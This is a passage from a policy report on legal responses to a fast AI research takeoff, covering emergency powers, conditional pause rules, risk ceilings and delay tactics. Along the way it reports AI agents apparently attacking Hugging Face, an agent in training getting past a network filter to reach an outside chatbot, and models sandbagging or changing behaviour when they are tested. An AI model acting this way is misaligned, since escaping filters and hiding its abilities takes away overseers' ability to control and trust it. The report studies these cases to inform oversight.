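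The increase is good evidence that agencies use the faster route more in an emergency, but GAO did not measure how many days each rule took or judge whether the agencies were right to claim good cause. The kind of rule also matters. The Small Business Administration, which ran the pandemic's loan program for small firms, issued 31 of the 116 interim final rules, more than any other agency. Companies would have much more reason to sue over a rule that halted AI training than over one that lends them money on easy terms, and a court might examine the agency's claim of good cause more closely.

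Export controls are easier to change quickly because the 2018 Act exempts them from the usual notice-and-comment requirement. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16, 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule on computing power that addressed a loophole letting Chinese AI developers rent time on restricted chips in overseas data centers. The rule came 18 days after the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, as a Chinese intelligence asset.

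Counting from that report, the rule took about as long as the 2008 bank rescue. But the House had passed its bill on remote access in January, so Congress had known about the gap for at least ten months. The rule shows that an agency can act quickly once it decides to, but may take a long time to decide.

### Emergency statutes

Congress can also move quickly. The table counts the days from a conspicuous shock to the President's signature on three emergency laws.

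| Law | Shock | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 45 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, the bank rescue | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, September 15, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 18 |
| CARES Act | National emergency over COVID-19, March 13, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 14 |

In each of these cases, legislators built on earlier proposals or existing programs. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft about a week after the September 11 attacks, and it had wanted many of the surveillance powers in that draft for years. Treasury officials had sketched a plan for rescuing banks in the spring of 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed. In 2020 Congress delivered much of the pandemic aid through existing programs, including unemployment insurance and a system of guaranteed loans to small businesses.

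Party leaders also agreed that something had to pass. The Senate approved the final Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 and the CARES Act by 96 to 0. Agreement among leaders was almost not enough in 2008, when the House voted down the rescue on September 29 even though both presidential candidates supported it. Share prices plunged that day, and the House passed a revised version that Friday.

An emergency statute can also speed up the rules that follow it. The CARES Act told the Small Business Administration to skip advance notice for its loan program, and the agency released the first rule six days after the President signed the law.

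Congress looks faster than it was if its response is timed from the shock rather than from earlier warning signs. Health officials confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 in January 2020, more than two months before Congress passed the CARES Act. Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, more than six months before Congress passed the bank rescue. Congress acted quickly once the danger was obvious to everyone. Much of a takeoff inside a company could resemble January 2020, when a few specialists were alarmed but the public could see little.

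The three laws also mostly spent money or gave the government new powers, and none required a leading industry to stop its main work. But an industry's opposition can collapse in an emergency. Banks had resisted duties to detect money laundering before the attacks, and the Patriot Act imposed them. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, Congress could turn to the emergency orders already drafted in the FRONTIER Act.

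### Emergency economic powers

If Congress had not acted, the President could try using the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to prioritize contracts needed for it. It also lets the government demand information from industry, by subpoena if necessary. With these powers, officials could probably get computing time or test results from a developer fairly quickly.

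President Biden used the information power in October 2023 to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. Critics objected that Congress had meant the power for surveys of industrial capacity, not for continuing supervision of an industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had settled the question.

Using the Act to stop research would be harder. A government lawyer might argue that the power to allocate facilities includes taking chips away from a dangerous training run. The developer would answer that the Act exists to get things made for national defense, which a ban on research does not do. The Act also restricts the President's control of the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defense. No court has decided whether the Act could cover a training run.

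The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is better suited to prohibitions. Once the President declares a national emergency, he or she can order a freeze on property, or a block on transactions, in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The order can take effect the day it is signed. It could cut a developer off from foreign customers, investors or suppliers.

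The Act's reach over domestic research is much less certain. The emergency must concern a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and the power covers property with a foreign interest. Foreign shareholders, or the danger that a foreign government will steal a model, might supply the foreign connection. A developer would reply that the danger comes from its own computers in the United States. It might also argue that the Act's exemption for "information or informational materials" covers a model's outputs or even its weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs, so a President cannot count on courts to read it broadly.

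Declaring an emergency doesn't guarantee speed either. In January 2021 Trump used the 1977 Act to order Commerce to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Commerce published its proposed rules three years later. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, its ban on other emergency powers would rule out using either statute against catastrophic risk from a frontier model.

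### What officials know, and whom they choose to stop

Officials can use any of these powers only if they know there is a reason to. In June 2026 the warning came from another company, Amazon, whose researchers had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Nolan (2026) writes in *The week that changed AI* that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, started the events that followed. Reuters's source described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns with officials that week.

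Amazon was unusually well placed because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers also had a released model to test. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own research, officials would have had to rely on the company, an employee willing to speak out, or their own inspectors.

The new arrangements between government and developers would only partly fill this gap. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models before broad release. Both arrangements depend on a planned release, so they would not cover a model that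 a developer used only internally.

Officials acting in a hurry may also be wrong. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. It also said researchers at the government's own AI testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. These claims come from the company subject to the directive, but it had some outside support. Two days after the directive, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The organizers of the appeal said the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

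A defender of fast action can accept that the order was a mistake and still prefer a government that can issue such orders. Customers lost a product for less than three weeks, but the damage may be permanent if officials wait for proof during a takeoff. This argument is reasonable for short orders but weakens as the restriction lengthens, because a mistaken order does more harm and officials can no longer say they had no time to check.

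Commerce might also have singled out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Reuters relayed a report that the administration was unlikely to put similar restrictions on other developers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the lack of a public explanation led some people to suspect that officials were targeting Anthropic. The evidence doesn't establish a motive, and Sacks gave a security reason. But the letter contained no general standard requiring Commerce to treat a competitor the same way.

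In a takeoff, an order against one developer could change who is ahead. At a pace multiplier of 10, a developer whose AI research stopped entirely for 18 days would lose about six months of progress at the old rate, while its competitors continued. An official who wanted to reduce the danger without favoring one developer would need to send several letters at once and know enough about each company to justify them.

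Governments can also face strong pressure to lift an order they issued quickly. Rozenshtein observed that both sides wanted a quick settlement in June, in the government's case because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Bove added that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Halting research at the leading developers would cost far more, so an administration might have trouble keeping a halt in place for the months a takeoff could last.

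### The companies' own pauses

Later in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own research without any government order. In July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18 it announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned frontier training run until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

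OpenAI went further in September. An agent in a training run got past a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Those are the activities that would drive a takeoff, and the Commerce letter had not forbidden them.

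A company can act this fast because its staff can see what its models are doing and need no legal authority to switch them off. It is equally free to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no regulator had to agree. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A takeoff would make a few weeks' lead more valuable, so a company would have more reason to keep its pause short.

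Even a short pause could give the government time to act. Two weeks is enough to sign an export order, and Congress passed the CARES Act in about that time. But officials could use that time only if the company promptly told them what had gone wrong.

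## The view that rules must be in place before the takeoff starts

Some researchers want governments to decide what to demand of developers years before they see the danger, rather than afterward, as officials do when they use emergency powers. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that governments must prepare policies for an intelligence explosion in advance and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks comes in. A legislature could then pass a law at its ordinary speed, and only the last few steps would have to happen during the takeoff.

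They propose three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer or slow an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. Because most of the information exists only inside the companies, developers would report standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems make and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They would also report how they decide to use a system more widely within the company. To slow an explosion, governments might limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, or work out with data-center operators how to pause particular research workloads. Preparing for the effects would include emergency plans and AI tools that help agencies work faster.

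Chan and colleagues offer these as options to consider, without drafting a rule or naming a threshold. They admit in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky", but a legislature would still need a workable definition.

### How a conditional rule works

Legislators who write a conditional rule have to choose an indicator and a threshold, name who reports the indicator and who checks it, and state the duty that applies once the threshold is reached. The rule also needs an appeals procedure and an expiry date.

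Suppose Congress required a developer to pause scale-ups of automated research whenever an audited pace multiplier passed 2. Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, so the law would need a substitute. One candidate is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score, which is among the 14 measures that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes for tracking the automation of AI research.

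Suppose also that this efficiency normally doubles every 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training. The computing power needed would then fall by 13% in four weeks at the normal pace, and by 25% at twice that pace. Measuring over a 13-week quarter would take longer but give a more reliable reading, because the falls would be 37% and 60%, which are easier to tell apart when test results are noisy.

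The table compares a version of the rule based on quarterly reports with one that relies on an auditor who already works inside the company.

| Step | What the rule provides | Weeks, quarterly reports | Weeks, embedded auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Measure the fall in computing power needed for fixed test scores | 13 | 4 |
| Threshold | Compare the result with a multiplier of 2 | 0 | 0 |
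| Reporter | Developer sends the figure to the agency | 2 | 0.5 |
| Verifier | Auditor repeats the tests and confirms the figure | 6 | 1 |
| Automatic duty | Agency gives notice and the developer pauses scale-ups | 1 | 0.5 |
| Appeal | Developer contests the finding | 4, if the duty waits for the result | 0, if the duty applies meanwhile |
| Total before the pause | | 26 | 6 |
| Expiry | Pause lapses unless the agency renews it | 13 weeks later | 13 weeks later |

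According to Kwon and Casper, some of these intervals exist in state law. The 13 weeks match the quarterly summaries that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The 13-week expiry resembles the 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act. The other figures are illustrative.

If the multiplier stayed at 2, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would happen before the pause began in the slower version, and about 12 weeks' worth in the faster version. A rising multiplier would widen the gap. The slower version could also take longer than 26 weeks. If the pace picked up midway through a quarter, that quarter's average might still be below 2, and the agency would learn of the change only from the next report. Nearly half of the time saved in the faster version comes from measuring over four weeks, which also makes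 a false alarm more likely.

A ban on adding chips would still let the developer run a better model on the chips it already uses, which is how the software-only loop speeds up. To prevent that, the rule would also have to bar the developer from upgrading the models that do the research.

### What existing laws require

Most of the laws now in force require reports, and none of the laws Kwon and Casper examined requires a pause when research accelerates. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each developer set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could make an internal model far more capable through many small changes without triggering a disclosure, if it classed each change as minor. New York does require large developers to register with the state, so officials know which companies to ask, but not which models those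 companies run internally.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a conditional rule. Companies that sign it must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools or uses more computing power to answer. The company judges whether a change is material. It must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a model kept inside the company, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

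A new law would therefore have to specify what companies measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think four of their measures are promising for confidential reports to governments:

- how far companies rely on AI in high-stakes research decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for instance by sabotaging experiments
- how companies divide their computing power among different uses
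- how much of their research spending goes on computing power

The spending figure should be fairly easy to calculate. But none of the four figures measures the pace of progress, and a company could automate most of its research without progressing much faster if experiments remained the bottleneck. A law might use these figures as an early warning and require a pause only when a direct measure of pace confirmed the warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also recommend using several measures together, because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

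### Proposals for pacing development

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for American law.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A looser version would require them to devote, say, 70% to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to judge whether a project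 really was safety research, because a company that used the safety share for capability research would bear the whole cost and hand the results to its competitors.

Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect if AI progressed slowly but a large effect in a fast takeoff, so people who doubt a takeoff is coming might accept it. The most ambitious option would cap risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if officials run it well, but also the hardest to run.

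These options rely mainly on embedded auditors, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. American nuclear plants already have resident government inspectors. According to the AI Futures Project, the research organization METR has had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic. The project wants the government and companies to choose auditors and agree on their access now. It also recommends trying out a safety share of 5% to 20% before anyone needs a larger one.

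The AI Futures Project doesn't think everything has to be ready in advance. It says the government could today require companies to slow down with "essentially no further preparation". This may be true of the practical work of a crude pause, but the legal authority to order one is less certain. The emergency statutes now available are poorly suited to halting domestic research, and the group says some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. The group also argues against waiting for the milestone it calls the Automated Coder, when AI fully automates software engineering, because by the time people agree that AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

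### A model of risk ceilings and deadlines

A cap on risk may conflict with a limit on delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a maximum monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay to every advance in capability. Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

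The main scenario takes its numbers largely from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The developer's computing power doubles every six months. The regulator will not delay any advance by more than 12 months, because a foreign rival might otherwise catch up, so the takeoff can last at most 30 months.

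Without further safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. To reach the ceiling, safety research would have to halve that risk about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work needs at least 17.2 months. That is 57% of the 30 months available, so if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises. The actual threshold is somewhat higher, because the developer also needs computing power to build the models.

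Under one policy that can keep both promises, the developer first does only safety research, then follows the original development path at the original speed. After a year's wait, the developer's computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it supports the capability research that previously required half. The rest can go to safety and customers. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

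These figures illustrate a trade-off and don't predict anyone's risk. The 75% is a judgment that the AI Futures Project offered as an example, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Even so, the model gives some support to early rules. Its safety period starts on the first day of the takeoff, so a law that took effect in month 6 would come too late to require it. A later pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. But Gan allows that safety research may be more productive later.

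A ceiling of 1% a month also allows more risk than it seems to. If the monthly risks add up to H, the total probability is 1 − e^(−H), so a company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would run a total risk of about 26%.

A rule could also reduce risk without slowing capability research, by moving computing power from customers to safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) estimates that such a rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff. Developers might resist this rule less than a pause, since no company would fall behind its own schedule, but it would leave much more of the risk than a pause would.

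### Preparing without regulating early

Rules adopted years ahead may impose costs for a danger that never comes. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that Congress should displace state laws on the design and training of AI models, while federal agencies police "demonstrated harms". This would spare developers unnecessary duties if no takeoff occurred, but in a fast takeoff, a harm serious enough to justify action might come too late for officials to do anything about it.

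*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while the government builds the ability to regulate competently later. The Institute for Law & AI, which published the essay, says this capacity will take years to build. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start only once the risks and benefits are obvious, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." Winter also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

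Building capacity has far fewer downsides than slowing research, and much of it would be useful even without a takeoff. But staff and expertise don't give an agency legal power. If Congress waited until the danger was clear to pass a statute, it would have to do so during the takeoff. A conditional rule avoids this by granting the power in advance, and it places little burden on developers until the threshold is passed.

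In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) think such rules could also ease political disagreement. They say full automation might only keep AI progress going at its current rate. A skeptic who believes this can agree to a high threshold, since they would expect the rule never to apply. The compromise may be harder to reach when legislators have to pick the number, because a threshold high enough for skeptics could seem too late to others.

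The condition could also concern the cost of complying with a rule. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with it. This suits duties such as testing and record-keeping. But in a fast takeoff, AI that can automate compliance might arrive only shortly before AI that can do AI research, which would leave little time for the rule to work. Automating compliance also wouldn't make a pause much less burdensome, since the main burden is the research that doesn't happen.

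### When the measure is wrong

Early rules can also measure the wrong thing. President Biden's 2023 order and the EU's AI Act both identified the most capable models by the computing power used to train them. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that did better on hard problems when it used more computing power to work on them. A training threshold doesn't count that extra computing power, so two models on the same side of it can have very different capabilities.

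Defenders of early rules can reply that the indicator should measure results. A measure of pace would register faster progress whether it came from training, longer reasoning or a method not yet invented. But it would depend on tests, which can quickly become too easy for developers' models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had already reached the top of all the company's cybersecurity tests. Once a model gets nearly every question right, its successor can't score much higher, and progress appears to stop.

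Congress could let an agency replace an outdated indicator. An ordinary rulemaking would probably take too long during a takeoff, so the statute would have to allow a faster procedure or name substitutes in advance. Kwon and Casper also describe a choice between two types of trigger. Rules based on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work, fit the danger well but depend on what companies report about themselves. A limit on the computing power a model uses over time is easier to check but may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

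Once developers know the indicator, they can also try to keep it low. A company could train a model to do badly on tests of research ability, which is called sandbagging. Under rules on computing power, it could generate training data before a pause and use it afterwards. It could also have another company generate data with AI and send it back, so the work counted as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data while the shares applied.

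It proposes that auditors counter sandbagging by briefly training the model on research tasks, which may bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance. It describes these methods as likely to work. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. A test could therefore mislead the auditor even if the company had done nothing wrong.

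### Disputes when the rule takes effect

A developer has the most reason to sue once the threshold has been passed and it has to stop work. It could argue that Congress had no power to pass the law, or that the auditor measured the pace incorrectly. A court might settle the question of Congress's power years earlier, although American courts often refuse to hear disputes that depend on events that may never happen. The developer can't challenge the measurement until the auditor has made it.

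Vague terms would make such disputes worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the law still had no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but a developer could still dispute the choice of tests or the baseline. Congress could reduce the delay by keeping the duty in force during an appeal and limiting the appeal to whether the auditor followed the prescribed method. A judge might still suspend the duty if the developer raised a serious constitutional objection.

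The rule also has to specify what happens if the verifier is late. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a framework that requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. Developers may release a model anyway if CAISI misses its deadline, so the requirement holds only if CAISI finishes on time. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. In the worked example, the law could instead start the pause as soon as the developer reported a multiplier above 2, and let the auditor check the figure afterwards. This would save up to six weeks but give developers a stronger reason to underreport the multiplier.

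### Powers that could favor one company

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government restrain every developer except one it favors. Congress might grant that power under an administration it trusted, and a later administration could use it this way.

Defenders can answer that officials already have powers they can aim at a single company, as Anthropic found in June 2026. A rule that set the same threshold and duty for everyone would leave officials less discretion than an emergency letter does. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for requiring all frontier companies to meet the same fixed shares of computing power. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare its records with the required percentage. The group prefers a cap on risk in principle, but that option is the most open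 to abuse because bias in an assessor's estimate of existential risk would be much harder to prove.

Even a rule that officials applied honestly could change who was ahead. If each company had to pause when its own multiplier passed 2, the fastest developer would stop first while its competitors kept working. The competitors would have a reason to lobby for a low threshold. Congress could avoid this by making every frontier developer pause once any of them passed 2, but companies whose own research had not sped up would also have to stop.

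## The view that a year of delay is enough for a developer

The developer with the fastest AI research has the most to lose from a rule that takes effect during a takeoff. It would not have to defeat the rule for good. If the takeoff lasted a year, the company would only need to hold the rule off for that year, and by then it might be too far ahead for the law to matter. The argument has four premises:

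1. Unless a rule forbids it, a developer may go ahead with automated AI research.
2. A takeoff can finish within the period of delay.
3. A delay is easier and cheaper to obtain than a favorable rule.
4. Later law cannot undo the lead that the developer gains in the meantime.

No single author makes the whole argument. This report reconstructs it, mostly from research on how AI could concentrate power. The closest published version is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country. In a footnote about a company building up industrial power, rather than about stalling an AI rule for a year, they say that lawsuits and legislation take years, that a chief executive could delay intervention, and that blocking a policy is easier than initiating one.

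### Support for each premise

The first premise describes how law normally works. In April 2025 Forethought pointed out that companies had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. California and New York have since passed laws that require confidential reports, but neither state requires a developer to ask permission before automating its research. The premise doesn't always hold, though, because officials can sometimes act without a new rule, as Commerce did against Anthropic in June 2026. A developer relying on delay would therefore also have to avoid alarming officials, which is easier if it keeps its best models inside the company.

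For the second premise, Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. About three years separated the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If progress is that fast, a year of delay is more than enough.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, describe a slower start. They calculate that if r stayed at its central estimates and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They assume that software efficiency first takes 4.5 months to double, and that each further doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. On those figures, the first twelve months would bring only about 17 months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the next five would bring nearly two years' worth. A developer that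 delayed the rule by exactly one year, starting from full automation, would then face it just as its research was becoming very fast.

The third premise rests on the footnote's claim about blocking, for which Forethought cites political scientist Frank Baumgartner's 2009 book on lobbying. The claim is plausible for American law, but whether it holds depends on what the developer wants to block.

The fourth premise is the most speculative. In one scenario in Forethought's paper, a government tries to break up a company but acts too late. The paper also argues that a company could extend a temporary lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else.

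But Forethought also notes that rivals might catch up by stealing a model's weights, or by copying its abilities more cheaply a year or two later. The delay argument mostly assumes that a lead would become decisive, which is a separate question.

The four premises also don't explain why a delay that leaves every developer free to continue would help one of them in particular. The best answer is that a leading company only has to keep its existing lead, so it would gain the most from delaying a pause triggered by each company's own multiplier.

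### Why blocking is easier than enacting

A federal AI bill must get past several people or groups in turn, any of whom can stop it. A committee chair can decline to schedule it, and may do so for reasons unrelated to AI policy. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a single panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes out of 100, so 41 senators can use the filibuster to block a bill that the majority supports. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and would need at least four Republicans to end debate. Republicans had the same difficulty in March 2026. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that the White House's plan to displace state AI laws would need agreement from Senate Democrats.

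The President can then veto the bill. Based on the November results, an override would need votes from about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every Democrat voted for it.

If the statute leaves the details to an agency, opponents can try to slow the rulemaking, including the White House review. Legislators may also agree to delay a law's duties until years after it passes. That can win votes, but it gives opponents time to ask for another postponement.

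This favors the blocker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bill must clear five such points and has an independent 80% chance at each. It becomes a binding rule about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). An opponent who lowers the chance at one point to 40% cuts the total to about 16%, while a supporter who guarantees success at one point raises it only to 41%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a popular bill does better at every point, so concentrating on one point may achieve less than this suggests.

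These obstacles protect existing laws, including ones that developers dislike. A company that wants Congress to displace a state law has to get a bill past the same committees and 60-vote requirement. Blocking a bill in Congress also doesn't stop states from passing their own laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, and he signed it anyway.

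Some people who favor a single federal standard think delay in Congress is hurting their side. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, told a panel that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). States keep adopting different laws in the meantime. A developer therefore loses little from delay mainly where no rule exists yet, because once a rule is in force, the developer needs someone to change it.

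### Three attempts to delay AI rules

The main attempts so far, two American and one European, differ a good deal in what they achieved.

| Measure | Rules affected | Length of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | State AI laws | 10 years | Senate removed it on July 1, 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 11, 2025 | State AI laws that officials consider "onerous" | No fixed length | Displaces no law by itself |
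| EU Omnibus, 2026 | High-risk duties in the AI Act | 16 months for listed uses, 12 months for AI in regulated products | In force |

Republicans attached the moratorium to a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the filibuster could not have stopped it. Senators still voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC and opposed the moratorium, credits the removal to an amendment by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025)). The margin overstates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

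This attempt came closest to affecting frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 within three months of the vote, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. A ten-year moratorium could have kept both states from enforcing those laws throughout a fast takeoff. But by Butler's account, the provision would have taken federal funding away from states that enforced AI rules, so California might have given up the money and kept its law.

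House leaders tried again in December 2025 to pass preemption by adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass by the end of the year (Kleinman, *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*). That attempt also failed. By March 2026 they were planning a third, as part of a package on children's online safety (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*).

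President Trump's executive order partly substituted for the statute that Congress hadn't passed. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Commerce had 90 days to identify those laws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. It also reports that Commerce's evaluation had stalled, so in this case the delay was protecting the states.

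The order can delay a state law only if a court agrees with the task force or the state backs down. Colorado arguably backed down when it replaced its AI law while federal and private lawsuits were pending. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. The order did not stop SB 53 from taking effect in January 2026, and New York enacted the RAISE Act after Trump signed the order.

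Federal pressure had more effect on Utah's HB 286, which had not yet passed. The White House's letter opposing the bill helped delay it by about a year. The bill would have applied directly to frontier developers, but only as a disclosure law.

The European postponement is the clearest success. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, arguing that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The change took effect in late July 2026, days before the first duties would have begun.

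The process of postponement took about eight months, while the Act took more than three years to adopt. This is decent evidence that a delay is easier to get than a new law. But the Act does not list using a model to build its successor as a high-risk use, and the Omnibus did not change the starting dates for general-purpose models. The postponement therefore gave a frontier developer almost no extra freedom in its research.

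The House draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but it would also have imposed new federal duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company hoping for an unregulated year would have gained little unless the state laws lapsed well before the federal duties began.

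### What the delays were worth

The main objection to the delay argument is that most of these rules would not have slowed a takeoff. A developer could have complied with all of them from the first day and still automated its research as fast as it could. The delays saved companies money and paperwork, which is reason enough to lobby for them. In public, supporters of preemption mostly cite the cost of complying with many different state laws, and nothing in the record shows that a developer was trying to win a takeoff.

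California's vetoed SB 1047 is a partial exception because it included a shutdown requirement, but it would not have limited how fast a company could improve its models.

No legislature has come close to limiting the pace of AI research, so past cases don't show how well delay would work against a rule that strong. Developers would presumably fight such a limit harder than they fight reporting requirements, but a legislature frightened enough to consider one would also be harder to stall.

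Defenders of the delay argument can reply that reporting duties matter because later action depends on them. Chan and colleagues want companies to report, among other figures, how they split research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate r, which they use to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

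Officials would also need a baseline for the pace of research. Suppose a conditional rule requires a pause when research runs at twice its normal pace. If companies start reporting a year late and the takeoff has begun, the first reports will cover research that is already faster than normal. The agency would have to reconstruct the earlier pace from company records, and the developer could dispute the result. Although reporting doesn't itself slow research, delaying the reports could therefore delay the pause.

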